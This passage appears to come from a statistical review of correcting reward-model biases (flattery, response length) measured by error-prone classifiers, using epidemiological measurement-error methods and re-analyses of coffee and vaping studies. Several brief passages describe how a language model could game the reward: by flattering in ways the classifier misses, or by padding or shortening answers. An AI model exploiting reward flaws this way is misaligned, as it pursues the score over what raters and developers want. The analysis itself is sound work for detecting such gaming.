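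A large residual fraction can leave only a small bias when the attribute is rare, because a rare attribute contributes little covariance in the first place. If the reward gap is one point, correcting with a 90% accurate classifier leaves a covariance of 0.09 at a prevalence of 50% and 0.055 at 10%. Nab and colleagues found the same pattern in treatment effects, where the bias is zero when nobody or everybody has the confounder and peaks in between. Because the residual fraction also changes with prevalence, a developer cannot apply the fraction from one set of responses to another in which the attribute is more or less common.

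### The bias in the weight on quality

The auditor from the previous section wants the weight on quality, α, and regresses the reward on quality and the flag together. Let ρ be the correlation between quality and the attribute. Without any adjustment, the bias is γ·Cov(Q, S)/Var(Q). To find what remains, consider how well quality still predicts the attribute once the flag is in the regression. In standardized units, quality has a correlation of ρ with the attribute and ρφ with the flag, because nondifferential error links the flag to quality only through the attribute. The coefficient on quality is then (ρ − φ·ρφ) / (1 − ρ²φ²), where it would be ρ without the flag. The share of the bias that survives is

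(1 − φ²) / (1 − φ²ρ²).

Carroll and Ruppert give the same expression for a continuous confounder measured with noise, with the measurement's reliability (the share of its variance that comes from the true value) in place of φ².

The formula agrees with results already calculated in other ways. In the simulated setting from Nab and colleagues, φ² is 0.72, ρ² is 0.23 and the unadjusted bias is −1.03. The formula gives a remaining bias of 33% of this, or −0.34, which is the bias they derived for ordinary regression. In the example at the start of the previous section, the formula gives an adjusted weight of 1.165, compared with 1.167 from averaging over flagged and unflagged answers.

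The surviving share exceeds 1 − φ² whenever quality and the attribute are correlated. When φ² is 0.64, the share is 36% for ρ = 0, 40% for ρ = 0.4 and 52% for ρ = 0.7. Carroll and Ruppert summarize this as "Collinearity accentuates attenuation". If quality predicts most of the variation in flattery, less true variation is left for the flag to capture, while the classifier makes as many errors as before. The same share of the flattery bonus at fixed quality survives when a developer estimates γ with exact quality grades in the regression and then subtracts the estimate from flagged responses.

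If quality grades are exact, a significance test of whether flattery affects the reward stays valid even with a poor flattery flag. The poor flag shrinks the estimated effect, but an effect of zero stays zero, so the test only loses power. A test of whether quality affects the reward is usually invalid with the same flag, because leftover confounding can look like an effect of quality.

If the quality grades are exact, a better flag always removes more of the bias. Results by Westfall and Yarkoni had cast some doubt on this, because they seemed to show that a moderately reliable measure of a confounder can be worse than a very unreliable one. Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, calculated the spurious correlation that remains after adjusting for a noisy confounder when the exposure has no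 effect on the outcome. That correlation falls steadily as the measure of the confounder improves. Westfall and Yarkoni's result appears only if the exposure is also measured with noise and the two measures are always equally reliable. When both have zero reliability, the measured exposure is pure noise and correlates with nothing, so there is no spurious correlation. If an auditor takes both grades and flags from one language model, replacing a very bad model with a mediocre one could therefore strengthen the spurious association between grades and reward.

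A developer who flags several attributes at once needs a matrix of reliabilities instead of a single φ². *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) sets out this form, in which errors in one flag can distort the weights on other attributes, even those measured exactly. Yang and colleagues simulated a case where the error in one variable had a correlation of 0.5 with a second, error-free variable. When the error's standard deviation was half that of the first variable, the weight on the second fell by 15%. A flattery classifier that raises more false alarms on long answers could similarly distort the estimated reward for length.

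### Comparing two responses to the same prompt

Reward models learn from pairs, so a developer may prefer to regress the difference in reward between two responses on the difference in their flags. This removes everything the two responses share, such as the difficulty of the question. It also removes much of the variation in flattery, because flattery is more common in responses to some prompts than others. A user who shares a poem, for example, will probably get two flattering responses.

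Let r be the correlation between the true attributes of the two responses, and suppose the classifier's errors on them are independent. The true difference has variance 2p(1 − p)(1 − r). The difference in flags has variance 2[q(1 − q) − rJ²p(1 − p)], and the covariance between the two differences is 2Jp(1 − p)(1 − r). The squared correlation is therefore

φ²(1 − r) / (1 − φ²r).

When r is 0.5, a φ² of 0.64 falls to 0.47, so the correction leaves 53% of the covariance instead of 36%. At a prevalence of 10%, the same 90% accurate classifier has a φ² of 0.39, and with the same r the correction leaves 76%.

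Taking differences between paired responses discards the true variation they share, but not the classifier's errors. Among 1,000 pairs with a prevalence of 50% and r at 0.5, 750 have two flattering responses or none, and 250 have exactly one. The classifier gives the two responses different flags in about 340 pairs. It correctly identifies the flattering response in 202 or 203 of these, but in 135 there is no real difference, and in two or three it flags the wrong response.

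Labour economists face the same problem when they study changes over time. *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021) reports reliabilities of about 0.9 for schooling, 0.8 for earnings and 0.65 to 0.75 for hours worked and hourly wages. It adds that the lower end may be more relevant for wages after differencing or controlling for other variables.

The loss is smaller if the classifier tends to make the same mistake on both responses, because shared errors partly cancel. This can happen when it misreads the prompt. A developer can also reduce the loss by choosing pairs in which one response usually flatters and the other does not. If r is −0.5 as a result, φ² rises from 0.64 to 0.73.

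### When the developer knows the bonus

Suppose the developer knows γ exactly, perhaps from a small set of carefully matched responses, and needs the classifier only to decide where to subtract it. Before correction, flattering responses score γ higher than others of equal quality. Subtracting γŜ reduces this gap by Jγ on average, leaving a fraction 1 − J. For the 90% accurate classifier, 20% of the gap remains at any prevalence, compared with 36% or 61% when the developer must also estimate γ from the classifier's flags.

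Dividing γ by J closes the average gap. With γ at 1 and J at 0.8, the developer subtracts 1.25 points per flag. Flattering responses then lose 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125 points on average and the others lose 0.125, a difference equal to the one-point bonus.

The correction is less accurate for individual responses. Of the 1,000 responses, 90 flattering ones end up 0.25 points too low. The 10 flattering responses that the classifier missed keep the full bonus, and 90 responses without flattery wrongly lose 1.25 points. A missed flattering response therefore scores 2.25 points higher than an equally good response that was wrongly flagged, a gap more than twice the original bonus.

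The variance of the undeserved part of the reward, counting both leftover bonuses and mistaken penalties, shows the cost. For responses of equal quality at a prevalence of 10%:

| Points subtracted per flag | Average gap left | Variance of undeserved reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 |
| 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.055 |
| 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.094 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 0.141 |

Subtracting 0.49, the slope from a regression on the flag, gives the lowest variance but leaves most of the average gap. Subtracting the true bonus raises the variance slightly above its uncorrected level.

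Dividing by J multiplies the original variance by (1 − φ²)/φ², so it reduces the variance only if φ² is above one half, the same value at which a regression-based correction halves the covariance. The developer therefore needs the same accuracy as before, about 85% at a prevalence of 50% and 93% at 10%. Below that accuracy, dividing by J closes the average gap but adds more undeserved variation than it removes. Estimating J well also requires responses with known true labels, as does regression calibration, which replaces the flag with the attribute's expected value.

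The same factor appears in research on automatic graders. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a training method that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. If a grader makes random mistakes when marking answers right or wrong, the average advantage of a good answer over a bad one is J divided by the standard deviation of the marks. A negative J reverses the direction of learning. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a language model can learn to trigger or avoid errors that depend on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, but not random errors. If the classifier missed the 10 responses above because of such a property, for example because they flatter the user through a question, the model can learn to flatter in that way and collect the full bonus. The J that the developer measured then no longer applies.

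### Exact length, noisy quality

The situation is reversed for length, which is measured exactly, while the quality grades contain errors. If the developer uses these grades to separate the effect of length from that of quality, some of quality's effect ends up in the estimate for length.

In the length example near the start, the coefficient on length was 1.8 with no measure of quality in the regression and 1 with a good one. If the grades contain random noise with a quarter of the variance of true quality, the estimate is 1.18. Subtracting this from long responses removes the 1 point they did not deserve, but also 0.18 points they earned.

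In *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, Fokoué (2026) simulated an extreme case in which length has no effect on human preference. A hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of the content and the length of the response. Preference is twice the content quality plus noise. A standard regression of preference on exact length and a noisy measure of content quality gives length a weight of about 0.53, when the correct weight is 0. A language model could exploit a reward built on this regression by padding its answers.

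By the formula from Carroll and Ruppert, the weight on length is the product of the true weight on content, the slope of content on length, and the fraction of the variance in measured content at a given length that is noise. For instance, suppose the true weight on content is 2, and content and length each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Noise with a variance of 0.85 then gives length a weight of 0.53 and reduces the weight on content to 0.94.

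Fokoué proposes double machine learning as the remedy. This method uses flexible models to predict both the outcome and the variable of interest from the confounders, then regresses the outcome's residuals on the variable's residuals. Fokoué reports that removing the part of content and preference that length predicts brings the weight on length to about zero.

The Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem casts doubt on this. In a linear regression, the coefficient on one variable does not change if the analyst first removes everything the other variables linearly predict from both that variable and the outcome. Removing length from measured content and preference therefore gives a weight on content of 0.94, the same as in the standard regression. To get a weight for length, the analyst would have to remove measured content from length and preference, and the result would again match the standard regression,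 at 0.53. Flexible models do not help if the variables are jointly normal, because the best predictions are then linear.

Fokoué's procedure can give a zero in two ways, but neither estimates the effect of length. A developer can keep the weight on content and leave length out of the reward. Padding then adds nothing to the reward, but only because the developer decided so in advance, and deleting length from the original regression would have had the same effect. Or the developer can reward only the part of measured content that length does not predict. That reward is uncorrelated with length, but at a given level of measured content it falls by 0.47 points for each additional unit of length, so a language model could raise its reward by shortening its answers.

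Double machine learning assumes that the analyst has measured the confounders. For the effect of length, the confounder is true content quality, and the simulation provides only a noisy version of it. In another of Fokoué's simulations, the confounder is observed exactly but has a curved relationship with the other variables, and the method reduces the bias from about 0.31 to less than 0.002. The method can therefore handle a complicated relationship, but correcting for noise in the confounder requires information about the size of the noise.

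### Where Bradley-Terry departs from the linear formulas

These formulas apply directly when a developer regresses the reward model's scores on flags, because the scores are numbers on an open-ended scale. If the developer instead estimates the weights from the raters' choices, the Bradley-Terry model makes the relationship logistic, and the formulas are only approximate. The approximation is good for small differences in score and gets worse for larger ones. The tangent at the midpoint of the logistic curve predicts that a response with a one-point lead wins 75% of the time, while the curve itself gives 73%. For a two-point lead, the tangent predicts 100% and the curve gives 88%.

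A noisy flag for flattery biases the weight on quality in logistic regression even if flattery and quality are unrelated, which does not happen in linear regression. Suppose one response is better by one point, and being more flattering adds two points that the developer does not observe. The better response wins 73% of the time in the half of pairs where the responses are equally flattering, 95% in the quarter where it is more flattering, and 27% in the quarter where it is less flattering. Its overall win rate is 67%, which corresponds to a lead of 0.71 points instead of one, so a model that omits flattery underestimates the weight on quality.

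Yang and colleagues measured both effects in a simulation with 5,000 observations. One variable was a yes-or-no attribute, present in 30% of observations, which the classifier labelled with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The other two variables were measured without error and unrelated to it. In linear regression, the weight on the misclassified attribute fell by 46.6%, almost exactly as the formula predicts, and the other two weights changed by 1% or less. In logistic regression, the weight on the attribute fell by 61.7%, and the other two fell by 15% and 16%. The true weights in this simulation were large, which makes the departure from linearity more severe.

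Errors in raters' choices also matter. Skarstein and colleagues note that random error in a continuous outcome usually makes estimates less precise without biasing them, but misclassifying a yes-or-no outcome can bias them. If raters click the wrong response 10% of the time, a one-point lead looks like 0.78 points and a two-point lead like 1.42. The larger lead shrinks by a larger proportion, so multiplying every lead by the same factor cannot correct the error.

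## Theory: what regression calibration and proxy variables can repair

A classifier's mistakes bias the estimates of both the bonus that the reward model gives for flattery and the weight it gives to quality. Methods from epidemiology can remove both biases with the right extra data. This is usually a validation sample, a set of responses that people have checked for flattery, but sometimes a second, independent measurement of flattery is enough. These methods correct average effects but don't identify which responses the classifier mislabeled, which a developer would need to know to score every response correctly.

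### Regression calibration, step by step

Regression calibration replaces the flag with the probability that the response really has the attribute. *Regression analysis with categorized regression calibrated exposure* credits Rosner and colleagues with introducing the method to epidemiology. Rosner, Willett and Spiegelman worked out the corrections for relative risks in a series of papers between 1989 and 1992. A review cited in *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (Boe, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) found it to be the most common correction for errors in an exposure.

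In the earlier example of 1,000 responses, the prevalence of flattery is 10%, and the flag has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. We assume for now that flattery is unrelated to quality and adds one point of reward. The developer first draws a random sample of responses and has people label them correctly. In this sample, the developer models true flattery as a function of the flag and every other variable that will appear in the reward regression. In this example, the flag is the only variable. Half of the flagged responses really flatter, as do 10 of the 820 unflagged ones, so the developer replaces a flag with 0.50 and the absence of a flag with 0.012.

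Next, the developer gives every response its new value, whether or not it was in the validation sample, and regresses the reward on these values. Flagged responses score 0.488 points higher than unflagged ones on average, and their values are also 0.488 higher. The slope is therefore 1, which equals the true bonus. Regressing on the raw flag would have given a slope of 0.49.

The new values are still wrong for almost every response, since each response is either flattering or not, but they work because the errors cancel within each group. Among the flagged responses, the value is 0.5 too low for half and 0.5 too high for the rest. Statisticians call this Berkson error, and it does not bias a linear regression as long as it is unrelated to the other variables. In a logistic model such as Bradley-Terry, calibration removes the bias only approximately. According to Boe and colleagues, the remaining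 bias is small if the association is modest or there is little measurement error.

The last step is to correct the standard errors. Ordinary software treats 0.50 and 0.012 as known, although they are estimates from a limited sample. Boe and colleagues simulated 1,000 studies of 2,500 people each, with 250 people in every validation sample. The software's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 91.5% of the time. A bootstrap, which repeats the calibration and the final regression on many resampled data sets, raised this to 95.4%.

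### What stays in the corrected rewards

The developer now knows that flattery earns one point. To correct the rewards, the developer can multiply that point by each response's probability of flattery and subtract the result, which takes 0.50 from each flagged response and 0.012 from each unflagged one. Flagged responses therefore lose 0.488 points more than unflagged ones, the same difference as in a correction based on a regression on the raw flag. Calibration divided the flag's effect by 0.488 and multiplied the flag by the same number, so the two changes cancel. Both corrections rank the responses identically, and 1 − φ², or 61%, of the covariance between reward and flattery remains.

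A developer who knows the true bonus can instead subtract the full point per flag. This closes more of the average gap but makes the scores of individual responses less accurate, as the previous section showed.

The surviving covariance shrinks only if the calibration model includes new information about the response. In *Home Endotoxin Exposure and Wheeze in Infants*, for example, the amount of a bacterial toxin in house dust had a correlation of only 0.29 with the amount in the air, which was the exposure of interest. With other covariates in the calibration model, the correlation between predicted and true exposure was 0.67. The same improvement in a flattery classifier would reduce the surviving share of the covariance from 92% to 55%.

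A developer could add the topic of the prompt, a second classifier's score or the length of the response to the calibration model. According to Boe and colleagues, an analyst can leave such a predictor out of the reward regression only if it carries no information about the outcome beyond what the other variables provide. Length does carry such information when raters reward it directly, so it has to go into the reward regression too.

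If compliments make responses longer, holding length fixed removes part of flattery's effect on the reward. Nutrition researchers face the same problem with body mass index, which helps predict how much people really eat but may also be a result of it. In one of Boe and colleagues' examples, the odds ratio of metabolic risk factors for a 20% higher energy intake was 0.85 with body mass index in the outcome regression and 3.76 without it. A method by Douglas Midthune keeps the index in both the calibration model and the outcome regression, then combines the coefficients to recover the total effect. It gave an odds ratio of 1.52.

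### Quality belongs in the calibration model

In the auditor's example, 60% of good answers and 20% of poor ones flatter. The weight on quality should be 1, but adjusting for the flag gives 1.17. A calibration model that includes quality estimates the probability that an answer flatters. For flagged answers, this is 0.93 if the answer is good and 0.69 if it is poor. For unflagged answers, it is 0.14 if the answer is good and 0.03 if it is poor. Regressing the reward on quality and these probabilities gives both a weight of exactly 1.

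If the auditor leaves quality out of the calibration, every flagged answer gets 0.86 and every unflagged one gets 0.07. These values only rescale the old flag, so the weight on quality stays at 1.17, the same as without calibration. The estimated flattery bonus is 0.93.

Boe and colleagues measured how much bias this mistake causes in a simulation where the exposure was the error-prone variable. Without any correction, the estimated effect was 50% too small, and with a correct calibration it was nearly unbiased. Leaving a confounder out of the calibration model made the estimate 10% too small. Including that confounder in the calibration model but leaving it out of the outcome regression made the estimate 125% too large, a bigger error than with no correction.

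As a result, no single calibration fits every analysis. A table that converts a classifier's flags into probabilities may be right for a regression that includes quality but wrong once length is added.

Calibration can do harm when the error is differential. Suppose flagged responses score an extra 0.2 points because of their warm tone, which raters like and the classifier mistakes for flattery. The raw difference between flagged and unflagged responses is then 0.69. Because calibration attributes the entire difference to flattery, it estimates a flattery bonus of 1.41.

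Something similar may have happened in *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction*, which used waist circumference as a substitute for visceral fat. The association between visceral fat and insulin resistance was 27% in the reference analysis and 30% with waist circumference used directly. Standard regression calibration gave 67%, as one would expect if waist circumference is related to insulin resistance in ways that do not involve visceral fat. Analysing only the random validation sample gave 26%.

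### Drawing the validation sample

Nab, van Smeden and colleagues, who wrote a software package for these corrections, list four sources of information about measurement error: an internal validation study, an external one, repeated measurements, and a calibration study. Boe and colleagues recommend an internal study where possible. Its sample comes from the data under analysis, so the other covariates are available and the calibration is likely to fit the main data.

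The sample also has to be large. If the developer labels 200 randomly chosen responses, only about 36 will be flagged. The estimated share of real flattery among these could easily be from 34% to 66%, which puts the bonus between 1.5 and 0.75 points. With 2,000 labels, the bonus range narrows to 1.12 to 0.90 points.

Labeling more of the flagged responses helps. Splitting the same 200 labels evenly between flagged and unflagged responses gives a range of about 0.83 to 1.25. Such a sample still gives correct probabilities of flattery for each flag value, but the sensitivity and specificity calculated from it are misleading. About 50 of the flagged responses and one of the unflagged ones will flatter, so the classifier will seem to have a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 66%, when both are 90%. The developer has to weight the responses back to their original proportions before calculating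 error rates.

*A weighting method for simultaneous adjustment for confounding and joint exposure-outcome misclassifications* (Penning de Vries, van Smeden and Groenwold, 2020) treats the true labels outside the validation sample as missing data. Selection into the sample may depend on any variables recorded for every response but, given those variables, not on the true labels. A developer would break this rule by letting annotators skip ambiguous answers. Sampling responses by their reward is allowed in a full likelihood analysis, but it biases simple regression calibration, which leaves the reward out of its model.

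Their method also handles errors that are differential and correlated across variables, which matters when one language model provides both the quality grades and the flattery flags. They started with data on 33,007 people from a study of statins and repeat heart attacks, where the correct odds ratio was 0.573, and introduced errors into both the drug record and the outcome. Ignoring the errors gave an odds ratio of 1.120, which made a beneficial drug appear slightly harmful. Correcting only the outcome gave 0.934. With true values for 30% of the people, the full correction gave 0.573, though this calculation used expected counts and so had no sampling noise.

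If flattery is a matter of degree, the human labels need not be perfect. Boe and colleagues show that calibration still works when the reference measurement has random error that averages zero. Yes-or-no labels lack this property, because an annotator can only underrate a flattering response and overrate any other. Their errors therefore carry over into the calibration.

Calibration can also add more error through random variation than it removes by reducing bias. In the logistic simulations of *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, regression calibration was nearly unbiased when the reliability of the measurement was 0.2 or more. At 0.2 or less, its mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, was larger than without any correction. The reliability of a flag is φ², and a classifier with 80% sensitivity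 and specificity has a φ² of 0.17 when prevalence is 10%. The paper's other method, simulation-extrapolation, adds noise to the measurement, observes how the estimate changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. It was biased when reliability was below 0.8.

*STRATOS guidance document on measurement error and misclassification of variables*, by Keogh, Shaw and colleagues, explains both methods for continuous variables and describes how to choose sample sizes for the main and validation studies. The second part, by Shaw, Gustafson and colleagues, covers likelihood and Bayesian methods, which model the errors and the outcome together.

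### Inverting the matrix of errors

The matrix method uses sensitivity and specificity, whereas calibration uses the probability of flattery given a flag. According to *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio*, Barron presented the matrix method in 1977 for nondifferential errors in two-by-two tables, and Greenland and Kleinbaum extended it to differential errors.

The auditor estimates the number of flattering answers from the number of flags. Suppose the classifier flags 580 of 1,000 good answers. If T of them are flattering, the expected number of flags is 0.9T + 0.1(1,000 − T), so T is (580 − 100) / 0.8, or 600. The classifier also flags 260 of 1,000 poor answers, and the same calculation gives 200 flattering ones.

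The same calculation works for rewards. The flagged good answers have earned 1,120 points in total and the unflagged ones 480. The 600 flattering answers must then have earned

(0.9 × 1,120 − 0.1 × 480) / 0.8 = 1,200

points, or 2 each, which leaves 1 each for the other 400. For the poor answers, the results are 1 and 0. Good answers therefore score one point more than poor ones with the same true flattery status, and the auditor has the right weight on quality without knowing which answers flatter.

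Sensitivity and specificity form a matrix that converts true counts into flagged counts, so the auditor multiplies the flagged counts by its inverse to estimate the true ones. *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2012) calls recovering a causal effect this way "effect restoration". It requires that the error rates are known and that adjusting for the true attribute would remove the confounding. If the error is differential, the auditor needs a separate matrix for each combination of quality and reward.

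The method also magnifies chance variation, because every entry in the inverse is divided by J. In a sample of 1,000 responses with a prevalence of 10%, a 90% accurate classifier gives an estimate of 100 flattering responses with a standard error of about 15. With sensitivity and specificity at 60%, J is 0.2 and the standard error is about 78, so roughly one sample in ten would give a negative estimate. When J is zero, the matrix has no inverse. Wood-Doughty, Shpitser and Dredze (2018) encountered this problem in *Challenges of Using Text Classifiers for Causal Inference* when they tried to predict a treatment from only a confounder and the outcome, without text. The predictions were too poor for them to compute an effect.

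Wrong error rates bias the result at any sample size, and the auditor can only occasionally detect them from the data. For example, if the auditor assumes a specificity of 90% but the classifier flags only 80 of 1,000 responses, the formula gives −25 flattering responses. A negative count is impossible, so either the assumption is wrong or the sample is very unusual. Most wrong assumptions give a plausible number, so the auditor doesn't notice them.

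### When a new policy writes the responses

A developer often validates a classifier on responses from one policy (the language model that writes them) and then applies it to responses from a newer one. Boe and colleagues warn that a calibration from outside the main data carries over only if the true variable and the covariates have the same joint distribution in both datasets; training deliberately changes that distribution.

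Suppose 10% of the old policy's responses and 30% of the new one's contain flattery, and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are still 90%. A flagged response now has a 79% chance of containing flattery, up from 50%. If the developer keeps the old probabilities of flattery, 0.50 for flagged responses and 0.012 for unflagged ones, the estimated bonus is 1.53 points when the true bonus is 1. If the rate of flattery instead falls to 3%, the estimate is 0.44.

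Pearl considers error rates more reliable and more transportable than the probability of the truth given the measurement. In this example, the matrix method would give the right answer with the old error rates. But a new policy may also flatter differently, for example with subtler compliments. If sensitivity falls to 60% as a result, the same calculation gives a flattery rate of 19% when the real figure is 30%. A developer can discover this only by labelling responses from the new policy.

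### Two flawed classifiers instead of labels

Kuroki and Pearl showed in 2014 that two measurements of a confounder can sometimes replace a validation sample. If two flattery classifiers make independent mistakes, only real flattery can make them agree more often than chance. Researchers can then infer how accurate the classifiers are from how much they agree.

In the auditor's example, let both classifiers have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Each flag has a variance of 0.2436, and the covariance between the two flags is 0.1536. The ratio is 0.63, which is φ², and the auditor has found it without a single label. If the classifiers are not equally accurate, their covariances with quality show which is better. Writing W and V for the two flags, the weight on quality in a linear model is

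[Cov(R, Q)·Cov(W, V) − Cov(R, W)·Cov(Q, V)] / [Var(Q)·Cov(W, V) − Cov(Q, W)·Cov(Q, V)].

With the numbers from the example, this is (0.35 × 0.1536 − 0.272 × 0.08) / (0.25 × 0.1536 − 0.08 × 0.08), or exactly 1. (Pearl's paper prints the formula with Cov(W, V) and Cov(Q, V) exchanged, but this version is the one that follows from his equations.)

Outside linear models, Kuroki and Pearl's approach needs at least one flag that is unrelated to the reward once true flattery is known, because it must first recover that flag's error rates. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2016) proved that an analyst can find the causal effect without recovering any error rates. The method tolerates some differential error. The first flag must be unrelated to the reward for a given quality and true flattery, though its mistakes may depend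 on quality. The second flag must be unrelated to both quality and the first flag once true flattery is known, though its mistakes may depend on the reward. The two flags must also be correlated both among good answers and among poor ones, and this is the only condition the auditor can check in the data.

For a yes-or-no attribute, the method changes the weights given to flagged and unflagged answers. Ordinary adjustment uses their shares of the whole data set, 42% and 58%, to average the rewards of both good and poor answers, which gives a quality effect of 1.17. Miao and colleagues' formula instead sets the weights so that the second classifier's average flag rate is 42% in both quality groups. Flagged answers then have a weight of 33% among good answers and 56% among poor ones. The weighted average reward is 1.4 for good answers and 0.4 for poor ones, a quality effect of 1.

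*An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea into a general framework, now usually called proximal causal inference. In its simplest version, the auditor regresses the second flag on quality and the first flag, then regresses the reward on quality and the predicted second flag. In the example, the weight on quality is again 1.

The coefficient on the predicted flag is γ/J = 1.25, because the method cannot separate the size of the bonus from the accuracy of the classifier. A developer who subtracts 1.25 for each flag closes the average gap between flattering and other responses, but with the drawbacks for individual responses described in the previous section.

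The framework also requires exact quality grades. If flattery can be absent, mild or gross, both classifiers need at least three levels, because the effect generally can't be identified when a proxy has fewer levels than the confounder. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test the independence conditions from data that don't include the true confounder.

### When both classifiers read the same text

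The assumption that two proxies are independent given the confounder is hard to defend when both are classifiers that read the same response. An ironic compliment, for instance, may fool both. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024) prove in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data* that two predictions from the same text violate this assumption, even when different models make them.

The remaining bias depends on how many mistakes the classifiers share. If the two flags have a correlation of 0.5 among responses with the same true flattery status, the linear formula above gives a weight on quality of 1.10. This is better than the 1.17 from a single flag, but about a quarter of the original confounding bias of 0.4 remains. The classifiers also appear more accurate than they are, with an apparent φ² of 0.82 when the true value is 0.63. If they make exactly the same mistakes, the second classifier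 adds no information and the weight returns to 1.17.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by using two texts. In their medical example, the unrecorded confounder is an irregular heart rhythm. One model predicts it from nurses' notes and another from echocardiogram reports. Different people write the notes and the reports, and the two differ in content and style. In theory a single model could read both texts, but their experiments with real clinical notes showed that two models were necessary in practice. They also use the odds ratio between the two predictions to decide whether to proceed.

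This remedy does not transfer easily to flattery. A heart condition exists apart from the notes and affects what several of them say, while flattery is a property of one response. The developer could split the response in half, but the second half would contain no evidence of a compliment in the opening sentence. The remedy suits traits of the raters better. If medical expertise influences both the prompts people write and the answers they like, two unrelated messages from the same user could serve as two proxies for it.

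A developer who has true labels for a validation sample could use them to measure the mistakes the two classifiers share, but could also use them for regression calibration, which does not need a second classifier.

### Sum scores and joint estimation

Psychologists rarely have true labels for traits such as motivation, which nobody can observe directly, so they ask many questions and combine the answers into a score. Perrett and Kanopka (2026), in *Measurement Induced Confounding*, examined whether adjusting for that score removes confounding by the trait.

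One study simulated 1,000 people whose motivation made them both more likely to attend college and likely to earn more. College raised income by 0.2 units. Each person answered 100 yes-or-no questions about motivation. The analyst adjusted for the number of "yes" answers, for a score from item response theory (which gives more weight to more informative questions), or for all 100 answers separately. Over 1,000 simulations, the average bias with ordinary regression was between 0.048 and 0.058 standard deviations. If these are standard deviations of income, the bias is over a third of the true effect, even with 100 questions. Inverse probability weighting did worse, with biases of 0.10 to 0.13.

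The more sophisticated score did not help because it predicts motivation from the answers alone and leaves out college attendance. Two people with the same answers probably differ in motivation if only one of them went to college. Calibration without quality did not help the auditor for the same reason. Perrett and Kanopka solve this with joint Bayesian estimation, which fits one model in which the answers, the decision to attend college and income all depend on the same unobserved motivation. This removed the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time without being wider than those of the other methods.

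They then tried the methods on data from an experiment that randomly assigned people to training in either mathematics or vocabulary. Keller and colleagues had turned it into an observational study with a known benchmark by keeping only the participants who got the training they had said beforehand they preferred. In the randomized experiment, mathematics training raised scores on a later test by an estimated 0.76 points. A 12-question pretest measured mathematical ability, the main confounder that could not be observed directly.

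| Adjustment for ability | Regression | Weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Sum score | 1.24 | 0.99 |
| Item response score | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| Separate answers | 1.19 | 1.19 |

Joint estimation gave 0.73, which is close to the benchmark. Part of that agreement may be luck, because this is a single data set and the benchmark also has sampling error. The regression estimates were further from the benchmark, and their 95% intervals did not include it.

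An auditor could copy this design by asking a language model a dozen questions about each response, such as whether it praises the user or avoids disagreement, and estimating flattery jointly with quality and reward. The joint model needs no true labels, because it estimates how informative each question is from how the answers vary together. But it assumes the answers are independent once the level of flattery is known. If one language model answers all the questions about a text, a single misreading can affect several answers, and the joint model will count that shared error as flattery. Perrett and Kanopka also assume linear effects with no interactions, and call this reliance on a correct parametric model the method's main limitation.

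## Simulations and re-analyses in epidemiology

Epidemiologists have used both simulated and real data to measure how much confounding remains after imperfect adjustment. Savitz and Barón, in *Estimating and correcting for confounder misclassification* (1989), expressed the result as a per cent adjustment, the share of the confounding bias in the exposure's effect that the adjustment removes. This share rises with the sensitivity and specificity of the confounder's measurement.

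Their example was coffee, smoking and bladder cancer. Suppose that coffee drinkers have 1.5 times the usual risk of bladder cancer, and that adjusting for a rough record of smoking lowers this to 1.2. If the per cent adjustment is 60%, this drop of 0.3 is 60% of the drop that a perfectly accurate record would give. The full drop is then 0.5, and coffee has no effect. If the per cent adjustment is 90%, the full drop is 0.33 and coffee drinkers still have 1.17 times the risk. To tell which is right, a reader needs to know how accurate the smoking record is, as well as the two published estimates.

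Later evidence points towards no effect. *Association between coffee consumption and risk of bladder cancer*, a meta-analysis of 16 prospective studies with over 2.1 million participants, found no association overall, but a raised risk among the studies that adjusted poorly for smoking. Studies with fewer cancer cases also showed a raised risk, so poor adjustment may not fully explain the difference. Among people who had never smoked, each extra daily cup multiplied the risk by an estimated 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.09).

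### Residual confounding in studies of vaping

*Considerations related to vaping as a possible gateway into cigarette smoking* (Lee, Coombs and Afolalu, 2019) calculates the effect of specific error rates. It examines whether teenagers who vape are more likely to start smoking because of vaping or because of traits they already had. Its authors worked for Lee's statistics consultancy and for the tobacco company Philip Morris, which has an interest in the answer.

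In the basic scenario, none of the teenagers has ever smoked. A fifth of them vape, and a fifth have a trait, such as a taste for risk, that quadruples the odds of starting to smoke. The trait is more common among vapers (45%) than non-vapers (14%). Vaping itself has no effect on later smoking, but the crude odds ratio between the two is 1.633. Adjusting for a perfect record of the trait would reduce it to 1.

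The published odds ratios after adjustment for an imperfect record appear to contain a small mistake. They match a calculation that weights the results for teenagers with and without the recorded trait by the squared inverse variance instead of the usual inverse variance. The table also gives the results with the usual weights. The last two columns compare the share of confounding that remains, on the log-odds scale, with the theoretical formula, (1 − φ²) / (1 − φ²ρ²).

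| Errors in recording the trait | Published odds ratio | With usual weights | Confounding left | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in both directions | 1.157 | 1.147 | 28% | 29% |
| 10% in both directions | 1.281 | 1.266 | 48% | 49% |
| 20% in both directions | 1.455 | 1.440 | 74% | 75% |
| 10% false positives only | 1.246 | 1.201 | 37% | 38% |
| 10% false negatives only | 1.062 | 1.067 | 13% | 13% |

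The formula comes from linear regression, but its predictions are within about a percentage point of the results for odds ratios. False positives leave almost three times as much confounding as false negatives, as the theory predicts for an uncommon attribute.

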